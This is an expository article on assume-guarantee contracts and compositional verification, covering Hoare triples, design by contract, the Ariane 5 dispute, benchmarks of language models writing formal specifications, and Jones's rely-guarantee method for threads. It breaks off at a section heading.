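# Assume-guarantee contracts: deriving guarantees about a composed model from guarantees about its parts

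## What a contract between components says

An assume-guarantee contract is a specification for one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about everything around the part with a guarantee about what the part will do as long as the assumption holds. The label on a phone charger is a crude example. The assumption is an input between 100 and 240 volts, and the guarantee is an output of 5 volts. If the charger is plugged into a 400-volt line, the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers write more exact contracts for software, circuits and control systems so that they can verify the parts separately and then deduce a property of the whole.

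Part of the motive for contracts is commercial. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how aircraft and car makers came to buy entire subsystems from outside suppliers, and how errors then surfaced late, during integration, causing delays and extra cost. A contract establishes in advance which firm is responsible for which failures. If a brake controller fails, the supplier has to fix it, unless the rest of the car violated the controller's assumption, in which case the carmaker does.

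The other part of the motive is arithmetic.

### Why engineers check systems in parts

Model checking is a family of methods in which a computer searches the states a design can reach for any that break a requirement. A component with 100 states is easy to search, but two such components have up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states, since any state of one may occur alongside any state of the other. Ten of them have up to 100^10 = 10^20 joint states, which would take a little over three thousand years to search at a billion states a second. Searching the ten components one at a time covers 1,000 states in total.

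This is the state explosion problem. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award essay by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, treats it as the main obstacle in the field. Emerson estimated that plain enumeration could handle around a million states, which is three of the components above. Researchers verified some designs with more than 10^20 states, and later some with more than 10^120, by storing sets of states as compact formulas. But those methods exploit regularities that a given design may not have, and Clarke notes that the explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

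Products that come in variants have the same problem. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) counts the configurations of a machine with N subsystems, each available in k versions. Testing every integrated configuration takes k^N analyses, while analysing the subsystems separately takes N·k. For ten subsystems with three versions each, that is 59,049 analyses compared with 30.

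Contracts also make maintenance easier. When engineers verify a system as one block, changing any part voids the result. Champion and Tinelli point out in *Reactive Systems and the Lustre Language*, a set of university course notes, that with contracts a team can replace a component and keep all the old results, provided the new component meets the same contract.

The figure of 1,000 states, however, leaves out the work of writing the contracts and showing that they fit together, and researchers still disagree about how much of the saving survives. It also leaves out a more basic difficulty. A component is open, meaning that its behaviour depends on whatever its users connect to it, and Capucci and Myers (2026) observe in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that a component is very unlikely to meet its specification in every environment. Anyone who checks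 a part alone therefore has to assume something about its surroundings, and the contract records this as its assumption.

### Two adjoining rooms

A small model makes the vocabulary concrete. Take two rooms that share a wall. Let x be the number of degrees by which the first room deviates from its set temperature, and y the same for the second room. At each time step,

- x becomes 0.5x + 0.4y
- y becomes 0.5y + 0.4x

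with both new values computed from the old ones. Half of a room's own deviation remains after a step, and four tenths of the neighbour's comes through the wall. If the first room starts 10 degrees too warm and the second exactly right, the pair (x, y) runs (10, 0), (5, 4), (4.1, 4.0), and so on down.

A *component* is a program, device or model with a stated interface. The first room is a component with input y and output x. A component's *environment* is everything it interacts with, including other components, so each room is part of the other's environment. *Composition* means joining components so that the outputs of some become inputs of others. Here, each room's temperature is an input to the other room's equation.

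A *behaviour*, or trace, is one possible history of the values of a system's variables. For example, the sequence that starts (10, 0), (5, 4) is a behaviour of the two rooms. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, describes a system by the set of all behaviours it can exhibit, and Benveniste and colleagues likewise define a component's implementation as a set of behaviours. Composing components then means intersecting their sets, so a behaviour belongs to the composed system exactly when every component allows it.

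Requirements on behaviours come in two main kinds, and Lamport gives a test for telling them apart. A *safety property* is one whose violation occurs at a definite moment. "Neither room ever strays more than 10 degrees" is a safety property, because if it fails, it fails at a particular step, and a thermometer log up to that step is enough to prove it. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, so no finite history can refute it. "Both rooms eventually come within 1 degree" is a liveness property, because it could still come true after a thousand bad steps. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. For example, the requirement that an ambulance eventually arrives is a liveness property, even though the patient's safety depends on it.

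One specification or component *refines* another if it can safely replace it. In Lamport's example, a clock that shows hours and minutes refines a clock that shows only hours, because a customer who ordered the hour clock could not object to the added minutes. The replacement may have only behaviours that the original allowed, but it need not have all of them.

### The contracts for the rooms

Each room gets the same contract, with the names exchanged. For the first room:

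- *Assumption:* the second room stays within 10 degrees, that is, |y| ≤ 10 at every step.
- *Guarantee:* the first room stays within 10 degrees, that is, |x| ≤ 10 at every step.

Both rooms start within 10 degrees.

Let A be the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumption, G the set that satisfy the guarantee, and M the set of the component's behaviours. Benveniste and colleagues define the component as meeting the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of the component that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the conditions in logical form. A valid implementation satisfies "A implies G", and a valid environment satisfies A.

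An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a component meets its contract whenever the assumption is false. Champion and Tinelli give the example of a stopwatch with one button to start and stop it and another to reset it. The assumption is that nobody presses both at once. The guarantees are that the count never goes negative, that a reset returns it to zero, and that otherwise it rises by one at each step while the watch is running and stays the same while it is stopped. If somebody does press both buttons at once, a stopwatch that shows −40 still meets the contract.

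The check for the first room takes one line. Suppose x and y both lie within 10 degrees now. Then at the next step

|0.5x + 0.4y| ≤ 0.5·10 + 0.4·10 = 9,

which is inside the limit of 10. The room starts within the limit, and a step from inside the limit lands inside it again, so the room stays there for as long as its neighbour does. The second room passes by the same sum. This is an instance of a general pattern that Capucci and Myers set out for machines with inputs and outputs. To certify one component, show that a good state plus an acceptable input leads to another good state, and that a good state always produces an output that satisfies the guarantee.

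The sum is 9, but the guarantee only requires it to be at most 10. The first room would therefore still meet its guarantee if |y| were as large as 12.5, since 0.5·10 + 0.4·12.5 = 10. A contract that assumes only |y| ≤ 12.5 and still guarantees |x| ≤ 10 refines the original one. A room that meets the new contract works wherever the old contract applied, and also with neighbours whose temperatures the old contract ruled out. In general, one contract refines another if its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker.

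However, each room's guarantee depends on the other's. The calculation for the first room assumes |y| ≤ 10, which is justified by the second room's guarantee. But the calculation behind that guarantee assumes |x| ≤ 10, which is what the first calculation was meant to establish.

In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study networks of linked subsystems, using a set of connected tanks as their test case. They warn that mutual assumptions can admit behaviours in which every party breaks its guarantee but is excused because the other party broke the assumption. For example, if both rooms stay 50 degrees above target forever, both assumptions are false, so the first room's contract permits x = 50 and the second's permits y = 50. The equations for the rooms rule this history out, but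 the two contracts, read as bare implications, do not. The solution uses the order of the time steps.

### From two rooms to a world model

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, against which someone can check safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for the predictor that an agent learns from experience; *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that are also open to formal analysis.) Nobody is going to write a world model of something like an electricity grid as a single block. Generators follow differential equations, breakers are either open or shut, demand is partly random, and a neural network may be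 doing some of the control. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's thesis for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives this sort of mixture as the reason for seeking a common framework in which modellers can combine different kinds of model. It is natural to build the whole from submodels, each a model of some part of the world, so that specialists can write the parts they understand and revise them one at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the way science approximates a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. The two rooms are a world model of this kind, with two submodels of one equation each.

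### Three questions about a composed model

Suppose a team assembles such a model from parts with contracts and reports that the whole is safe. That claim depends on the answers to three separate questions, and the team can easily answer only one of them and write as if it had answered all three.

1. Does each part meet its contract?
2. Do the contracts together imply the property wanted of the whole?
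3. Are the assumptions true of the world?

In the rooms example, the sum that came to 9 shows whether each part meets its contract. It involves only one equation at a time and requires no knowledge of the building.

Whether the contracts imply the system property depends on how the components are connected, not on their equations. Capucci and Myers require that the components' guarantees, together with whatever comes from outside the system, imply each component's assumption, and that the guarantees also imply the property of the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) divides its proofs in the same way for machines that contain a neural network. One half shows that the network meets a specification. The other half shows that *any* function meeting that specification makes the machine safe, so an engineer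 who retrains the network has to redo only the first half.

Contracts can fail to imply a property that is true of the model. For example, under the equations, the difference between the two room temperatures, x − y, shrinks to a tenth of itself at every step, so after one step the rooms are never more than 2 degrees apart. The guarantees only keep each room between −10 and 10, which allows a gap of 20. A team with only these contracts cannot prove the 2-degree bound, and a checking tool will return counterexamples that the real equations would never produce. Champion and Tinelli list such spurious counterexamples among the method's drawbacks. The team can write a more informative contract or look inside the component, but either option adds back some of the work that the contracts saved.

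Neither calculation shows whether the assumptions hold in the real building. Suppose the wall is thinner than the modeller believed, so that 0.6 of the neighbour's deviation comes through at each step instead of 0.4. If both rooms start with a deviation of 10 degrees, the deviations rise to 11, then 12.1, then 13.3, and keep growing by 10% at each step. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a building with the thicker wall.

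Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Because the assumptions may hold only part of the time, they want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise calls for evidence from deployment to reveal when an assumption made during verification is no longer true. Ammann expects the problem to grow relative to others, because as machines take over the search for proofs, people will still have to trust, and carefully audit, the specifications and the assumptions around them.

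Lützow and colleagues try to build the answer into the submodels. Their models predict a set of possible outcomes at each step instead of a single one, and they widen the set until it encloses measurements from the real device, a car's brake system on a test bench. The set should enclose everything the device could do, but they can enforce this only for the test runs they have recorded, so the guarantee is statistical. Applied to the rooms, the method would replace 0.5x + 0.4y with 0.5x + 0.4y + w, where w is an error whose maximum size would have to be determined from data. The local check has a margin of exactly 1 degree, so both contracts still hold if measurements show that w never exceeds 1 degree. If the error can be larger, the check fails, and someone has to rewrite the contracts or insulate the wall.

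## Preconditions and postconditions for programs, from 1969

Contracts were first expressed mathematically for sequential programs, in which one instruction runs at a time and nothing else changes the variables. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967, and to Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. Hoare, then at Queen's University Belfast, wanted programmers to derive a program's properties from its text, much as geometers derive theorems from axioms.

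His basic statement, the Hoare triple, is now usually written {P} S {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. In contract terms, P is the assumption and Q the guarantee.

Hoare gave a handful of rules for deriving triples. For an assignment x := e, take the condition wanted afterwards and write e wherever it contains x; the result is what must be true beforehand. For two programs run in sequence,

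{P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} together give {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

This is already a rule for composing contracts, since the guarantee of S₁ is the assumption of S₂. For a loop, the programmer has to find an *invariant*, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant is true when the loop starts, it is still true when the loop ends.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2), (2, 3). The invariant x = r + y·q holds at the start because x = x + y·0, and each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and r is less than y, so r is the correct remainder and q the correct quotient.

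With y = 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. The triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare listed this as a deficiency of his rules. A triple expresses a safety property, so termination, which is a liveness property, needs a separate proof.

### One proof per procedure

Hoare's rules did not cover subroutines, but he described how proofs would use them. A programmer would prove a subroutine's precondition and postcondition once, and the result would serve as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls it. ESBMC's *Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, the documentation of a current verifier for C programs, describes the same idea as two operations:

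- *Enforce*, once per procedure: assume the precondition, run the body, and check the postcondition.
- *Replace*, at every call: check the precondition, discard all information about the variables that the procedure may change, and assume the postcondition.

Take a bank customer with two balances, `current` and `savings`, and a procedure withdraw(n) that takes n out of `current`. Its body is the single assignment current := current − n, and its contract is:

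- *Precondition:* 0 ≤ n ≤ current
- *Postcondition:* current = old(current) − n, and current ≥ 0
- *May modify:* current

Here old(current) means the balance before the call. By the assignment rule, the postcondition holds after the assignment if current − n = old(current) − n and current − n ≥ 0 hold before it. The equation is true because `current` still has its old value, and the inequality follows from the precondition.

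Suppose a transfer calls withdraw(30) and then adds 30 to `savings`, starting with 100 in `current` and 50 in `savings`. The verifier checks that 0 ≤ 30 ≤ 100, discards the value of `current`, and uses the postcondition to conclude that it is now 70. `savings` goes from 50 to 80, so the total is still 150. The verifier reaches this result without reading the body of withdraw.

The line "may modify: current" is the *frame condition*. Without it, a version of `withdraw` that also sets `savings` to zero would meet the contract, and the customer would end the transfer with 70 + 30 = 100. The verifier uses only the contract at the call, so it could not rule out that version or prove that the total stays at 150. With the frame condition, the enforcing step rejects any body that modifies `savings`, so everything established about `savings` before the call still holds afterwards.

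Contracts save more work when calls are nested more deeply. Suppose there are ten procedures, and each except the last calls the next one twice. A tool that copies each body into its callers analyses the last body 2^9 = 512 times. A tool that uses contracts analyses each of the ten bodies once, along with the 18 calls.

The circularity in the two-room example mostly disappears here, because the calling code has to establish the precondition before the procedure starts. It returns with recursion, because the proof of a procedure that calls itself uses the procedure's own contract for the inner call. This is valid for a Hoare triple because a call that finishes contains only finitely many nested calls, so the contract can be proved for the innermost call first and then for each call around it. This reasoning assumes that no other thread changes `current` while `withdraw` is running.

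### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer built preconditions and postconditions into the programming language Eiffel, and from 1986 he promoted the approach as *design by contract*. The name comes from an analogy with business, in which the calling code is a client and the procedure is a supplier. Each condition is an obligation for one of them and a benefit to the other. The client must ensure that n ≤ current, so the supplier doesn't have to handle overdrafts. The supplier must reduce the balance by exactly n.

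Meyer also gave each class (a type of object together with its procedures) a *class invariant*, a condition that every object of the class must satisfy between calls. For a bank account, the invariant might be current ≥ 0. Each procedure may assume that the invariant holds when it starts and must ensure that it holds on return, but may break it in between.

These conditions determine who has to fix a bug. If a precondition is false when a procedure is called, the mistake is in the calling code. If the precondition was true but the postcondition or the invariant is false when the procedure returns, the mistake is in the class. Carmakers want the same division of responsibility with their suppliers. Meyer's method also discourages defensive programming, in which a procedure tests its own inputs and returns an error message that the caller has to decide how to handle.

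### When one type can replace another

Object-oriented programs often use a subtype in place of the original type, so a call to withdraw may run code written years after the caller. In 1994, Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out when this substitution is safe. The subtype's precondition must be the same or weaker, and its postcondition the same or stronger. An account that pays out only multiples of 10 breaks the rule, because a call with n = 35 that met the original precondition now violates the subtype's.

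The exact condition is slightly more generous. Foster, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2017), in *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts*, state it as a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. A contract with precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ can replace one with P and Q exactly when

P implies P′, and (P and Q′) implies Q.

The new postcondition has to be as strong as the old one only in cases that the old precondition allowed. For example, an account with an overdraft of 200 has the precondition 0 ≤ n ≤ current + 200 and only current = old(current) − n as its postcondition. The postcondition no longer includes current ≥ 0, but that still follows whenever n ≤ old(current), so the new contract can replace the old one.

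The overdraft account is still not a proper subtype if the original class has the invariant current ≥ 0, because a subtype may strengthen an invariant but not weaken it. Other code could overdraw the account to −150 and then pass it to a procedure that relies on the balance never being negative. Checking each call separately would not have revealed this problem. Liskov and Wing's rule is an early form of the contract refinement that allowed the first room to have a warmer neighbour.

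### The Ariane 5 dispute

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed about 40 seconds after takeoff. Its guidance software included a module from Ariane 4 that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number always fit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

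Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, put the loss at $500 million and concluded that nobody should reuse a module without a contract. A precondition on the conversion would have recorded the limit where the Ariane 5 team could see it, and the team would have had to check that the new rocket stayed within it.

Ken Garlington, replying on Usenet the same month, agreed with much of the article but not with its account of the failure. As he read the inquiry's report, the software did handle the error through a higher-level routine, which caught it and deliberately shut the unit down because the designers thought such an error was more likely to come from faulty equipment than from a software mistake. He was unsure that writing the condition into the source code would have been better. In a longer critique that August, he disputed that design by contract would have been enough to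 save the rocket. Jézéquel and Meyer replied that they had not claimed this and had only wanted to raise interest in contracts for reusable software. Garlington also noted that none of the method's supporters had reported any experience building safety-critical real-time systems.

Peter Ladkin reviewed the exchange in a piece published by the University of Bielefeld (1998). He called Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's critique broadly correct, but used a different argument to reach a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's.

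Garlington was right that checking the precondition during flight would not have helped. The check would have failed at the same moment as the conversion, and the same planned response would have shut down the same unit. A check during testing would have helped only if somebody had tested the module on Ariane 5's trajectory, which nobody did. A proof would have required a stated limit on horizontal velocity before launch, which supports Jézéquel and Meyer. But if an engineer had entered Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have been valid only for Ariane 4.

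### Checking contracts and proving them

Programs can test their contracts as they run, or a tool can try to prove them beforehand. For example, suppose a function returns its input x unchanged, with the precondition that x is not 1 and the postcondition that the result is not 2. The function breaks its contract when x = 2, which the precondition allows. A prover rejects the function immediately. A run-time check finds the error only when a call passes in 2, which may not happen until the software is in use. Many teams also turn the checks off in the released version to make it run faster.

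Run-time checks take much less work to adopt, however, and mainstream languages have moved toward them. C++26, the 2026 edition of the C++ standard, adds preconditions, postconditions and assertions to the language. Compiler settings determine whether a program tests them and whether it stops when one fails. C++26 has no frame conditions or class invariants, and it does not require compilers to prove that the conditions hold.

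Four current verifiers do attempt the proof:

| Tool or standard | Language | Assumption | Guarantee | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | a subset of Ada | Pre | Post | Global |
| Dafny | its own | requires | ensures | modifies |
| Frama-C | C | requires | ensures | assigns |
| ESBMC | C | requires | ensures | assigns |
| C++26 | C++ | pre | post | none |

All four work on one procedure at a time and replace each call with the called procedure's contract. They turn the code and its contract into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to show that the formulas always hold. Frama-C's proof plug-in starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code, much as the assignment rule does for withdraw. Loops still take manual work because somebody usually has to supply the invariant. According to ESBMC's documentation, weak contracts also still produce spurious counterexamples.

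### Contracts written by language models

Contracts and invariants take skilled people a long time to write, so researchers have been testing whether language models can write them. Models now do very well on short programs when they are given the contract and only have to write the proof. In DafnyBench, a benchmark from 2024, models restore the hints that Dafny needs to complete a proof. The best model at the time succeeded on about 68% of the programs, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for a later model.

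Language models have solved harder problems more recently. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with contracts for a verifier called Verus. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, a correct contract for 57.16% and an acceptable proof for 13.82%. It produced all three together for only 6.76%. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the programs and contracts into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

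A better model is only part of the explanation. On the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 when it could see the error messages and try up to ten times. *Eureka* (2026) lists a similar gap on another benchmark, VERINA. General-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the problems, even with 128 independent attempts at each, while agents that revised their work using Lean's error messages proved at least 84.7%.

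The verifier's approval is much weaker evidence that the code is correct when the model also writes the contract, because a weak contract is easy to satisfy. If withdraw guaranteed only that current ≥ 0, a body that emptied the account would still pass verification.

In the most extreme case, the contract is missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ran an existing method for generating Dafny programs with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval's 164 short problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted ones had any postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues blame the success measure, since the example in the method's prompt has no postcondition either. They also built a method that requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 14.82% of its verified programs for VeriContest's LeetCode problems still failed hidden tests.

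More often the contract is there but omits something. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,081 machine-written contracts, all accepted by Verus along with their programs, with reference contracts. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9]. Using essentially Liskov and Wing's rule, Verus proved that 69.4% of the contracts were at least as strong as their references. At most the other 30.6% were too weak, because a failed proof does not establish a real difference. Only 42.3% of the contracts passed all three of the study's checks for meaning. The contracts came from older models such as GPT-4o, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of the 61 reference contracts they examined.

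A model given faulty code may also write a contract that matches the fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that failed to meet it, without mentioning the failure. For 903 such programs, GPT-5.5 produced 727 contracts in valid syntax, and 33 of them let the faulty program pass. Six of the 33 were too weak to expose the bug, and the other 27 described the program's wrong behaviour as if it were the requirement. GPT-5.4 mini did worse, letting 83 of 490 faulty programs pass. Most contracts did block the faulty program, but often for the wrong reason. The study could confirm that GPT-5.5's contract was faithful to the requirement for only 26% of the 903 programs.

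Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested contracts that models wrote for the HumanEval problems in the proof assistant Rocq, and found that the models failed mainly by writing invalid syntax. The contracts that accepted all the correct outputs also rejected the wrong ones, which suggests that weakness was not the main problem. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05%. But when the same model had to prove that contracts written by human experts accepted the correct outputs, it succeeded for only 30.49% of them, so the score reflects the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the contracts.

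How much harm a weak contract does depends on where it sits in the system. If `withdraw` guarantees too little, the proof of the transfer that calls it fails, and somebody notices. Tests can expose weak contracts in the same way. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together annotated 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs well enough to verify them. The assertions in the test suites, with a few additions, exposed every defective contract.

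The outermost contract has no caller, so even careful reviewers can miss a weakness in it. While building VeriContest, Xie and colleagues had experts review every contract, then tested the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs. They found 60 incomplete postconditions. One accepted −9 and −8 as the output of a function that should return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if the number is absent.

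## Programs that share variables and rely-guarantee reasoning, from 1976

The proof of `withdraw` assumed that nothing else changes `current` while the procedure runs. That assumption can fail when a program has several threads, which are sequences of instructions running at the same time on the same memory. Suppose `current` is 100 and two threads both try to withdraw 80. Both confirm that 80 ≤ 100 before either subtracts 80, so the balance ends at −60. The precondition was true when each thread checked it, but false by the time the slower thread subtracted.

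It would be convenient to have a rule that takes a Hoare triple for each thread and produces a triple for the two together. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, gives an example that rules this out. Take two small programs:

- P sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to x.
- Q sets x to 2.

P and Q both finish with x = 2 from any starting state when run alone, so they satisfy exactly the same triples. If two copies of Q run side by side, x still ends at 2. But if P runs beside Q, P can set x to 1, Q can set it to 2, and P can add 1, leaving x = 3. A rule that used only the triples would have to prove "x ends no higher than 2" for both pairs or for neither. Triples don't describe a thread's intermediate states, which another thread can read and change.

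### Checking one proof against another

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, extended Hoare's rules to threads. The programmer first proves each thread as if it ran alone, writing an assertion before every instruction and one at the end. The programmer then checks that no instruction in either thread can make an assertion in the other thread's proof false. Proofs that pass this check are *interference-free*, and their conclusions can be combined.

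For example, let x start at 0. Thread A adds 1 and thread B adds 2, each in a single indivisible step.

| Thread | Assertion before | Assertion after |
|---|---|---|
| A | x is 0 or 2 | x is 1 or 3 |
| B | x is 0 or 1 | x is 2 or 3 |

B's step cannot falsify "x is 0 or 2". B runs only when x is 0 or 1, so if both assertions hold then x is 0, and B changes it to 2, which is allowed. B's step cannot falsify "x is 1 or 3" either, because x must then be 1, and B changes it to 3. The two checks of A's step against B's assertions work the same way. When both threads have finished, x is 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it is 3.

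The number of checks grows quickly. If two threads have ten instructions and eleven assertions each, the test requires 2 × 10 × 11 = 220 checks. More seriously, the test needs the assertions inside the other thread's proof, which don't exist until somebody has written and proved that thread. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, considered this unacceptable for developing large programs, because a team could finish both threads and only then discover that they had relied on a mistaken assumption. Lamport, who had published a similar method in 1977, makes a related criticism in a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He regards the method as one way of organising a proof about the whole program at once, and thinks people missed this for about ten years because the method resembles Hoare's logic.

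For some very simple programs, the method also needs more than assertions about the program's own variables. Suppose threads A and B each add 1 to x, which starts at 0, so x should end at 2. A University of Bremen note shows that no assertions about x alone can prove this. A's first assertion must be true when x = 0, so its last assertion must be true when x = 1. The same goes for B. Since both final assertions are true when x = 1, together they can't imply x = 2.

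The remedy is to add *auxiliary variables*, which the proof uses but the program never reads. A sets a variable `a_done` from 0 to 1 in the same indivisible step as its addition, and B does the same with `b_done`. Then x = a_done + b_done at all times, so x = 2 at the end. Deleting the auxiliary variables afterwards doesn't affect the result.

### Rely and guarantee relations

Jones's answer, which he developed in his Oxford thesis of 1981, was to put the interference into the specification. A thread's specification has four parts. Two are the precondition and postcondition of a Hoare triple, and the other two are new:

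- *Rely:* a relation that every change made by other threads must satisfy.
- *Guarantee:* a relation that every change made by this thread must satisfy.

A relation compares an earlier state with a later one. If x′ is the later value of x, the relation x′ ≤ x means that x may decrease but not increase. In contract terms, the rely is part of the assumption, along with the precondition, and the guarantee relation is part of the guarantee, along with the postcondition. Jones required both relations to be reflexive and transitive, so each must allow the state to stay the same and, if it allows two successive changes, must also allow their combined effect. A thread that pauses and resumes is affected only by the combined effect of whatever the other threads did in the meantime.

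Write S : (pre, R, G, post) when thread S meets a specification with rely R and guarantee G. The parallel rule, in the form that Amadio proves, starts from

S₁ : (pre, R₁, G₁, post₁) and S₂ : (pre, R₂, G₂, post₂)

and concludes that the two threads running in parallel meet (pre, R, G, post), provided that

- R ∪ G₂ ⊆ R₁, so S₁ can tolerate any change made by S₂ or by threads outside the pair;
- R ∪ G₁ ⊆ R₂, so S₂ can tolerate any change made by S₁ or by outsiders;
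- G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊆ G, so the pair keeps its promise to outsiders;
- post₁ ∩ post₂ ⊆ post, so the two postconditions together imply the one wanted.

The guarantee relations must also allow "no change". The rule doesn't refer to either thread's code or proof, so two teams can agree on the specifications and then work separately.

Each thread's guarantee depends on the other's, as it did for the two rooms. The proof of the rule avoids circular reasoning by considering the earliest step that breaks its own thread's guarantee. Suppose S₁ takes that step. Every earlier step by S₂ satisfied G₂, so until then S₂ had made only changes that S₁'s rely condition allows. S₁'s specification therefore requires this step to satisfy G₁, so no such step can exist.

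In addition to the checks in Hoare's logic, proving a single thread now requires checking that its precondition and postcondition are stable under its rely. A condition is *stable* under a relation if no change the relation allows can make it false. For example, "x ≤ 5" is stable under x′ ≤ x, but "x = 5" is not. If a condition isn't stable, the usual remedy is to weaken it until it is.

### A parallel search

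Jones tried his method on a program that Owicki and Gries had also verified. The program finds the first position in an array where some property holds, using one thread for the even positions and one for the odd. For example, if the property is being negative and the array x holds 4, 7, 1, 9, −3, −2, 6, −5, the program should return 5.

Two shared variables, `even` and `odd`, start at 9, one more than the length of the array. Each thread writes to its own variable and reads both. The even thread runs this code:

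```
i := 2
while i < min(even, odd):
    if x[i] < 0 then even := i
    i := i + 2
```

The odd thread is the same except that it starts at 1 and sets `odd`. When both have finished, the answer is min(even, odd). The specifications are:

| | Even thread | Odd thread |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | even = odd = 9 | even = odd = 9 |
| Rely | x and `even` don't change; `odd` never rises | x and `odd` don't change; `even` never rises |
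| Guarantee | x and `odd` don't change; `even` changes only by falling to a position that holds a negative number | x and `even` don't change; `odd` changes only by falling to a position that holds a negative number |
| Postcondition | no even position below min(even, odd) holds a negative number | no odd position below min(even, odd) holds a negative number |

The proof takes four steps.

1. *Each guarantee implies the other thread's rely.* The odd thread changes only `odd`, and only downwards, which is what the even thread relies on. The reverse holds too.
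2. *The postconditions are stable.* If the odd thread lowers `odd`, then min(even, odd) stays the same or falls. There are then no more positions below it than before, so the even thread's postcondition remains true. (The precondition is not stable, since `odd` may already have fallen before the even thread starts, but "even = 9 and odd ≤ 9" is, and the proof of the even thread needs no more than that.)
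3. *The code meets its specification.* Suppose the even thread finds that 6 < min(9, 9) and enters the loop, and the odd thread then sets `odd` to 5. The loop condition is now false, but the even thread is already inside. It looks at position 6, finds −2 and sets `even` to 6. This wastes a little time but does no harm. The guarantee requires `even` to fall, so the proof needs i < even at the assignment, and that half of the loop condition is stable because nobody else writes to `even`.
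4. *The results combine to give the answer.* The two postconditions together imply that no position below min(even, odd) holds a negative number. The guarantees imply that each variable is either still 9 or the position of a negative number. So the minimum is the first such position, or 9 if there is none. Here it is min(6, 5) = 5. If the odd thread is fast enough to stop the even thread before position 6, it is min(9, 5) = 5.

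Step 4 depends on the guarantees. A thread that set `even` to 1 and stopped would satisfy both postconditions, because there are no positions below 1, but the program would return the wrong answer.

Jones had started from a more abstract design in which any number of threads share a single variable t, the best position so far, and rely only on t never rising. He then represented t as min(even, odd). The guarantees carried over to the new design, but the rely conditions did not, since "the minimum never rises" does not imply "`even` doesn't change", so he had to prove again that the threads were compatible. Verified parts may therefore need a new compatibility proof when somebody changes how the shared data is stored, even if the change itself is harmless.

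Jones cautioned that two examples did not make a development method. His rules also did not cover deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever.

### Loops, recursion and groups of threads

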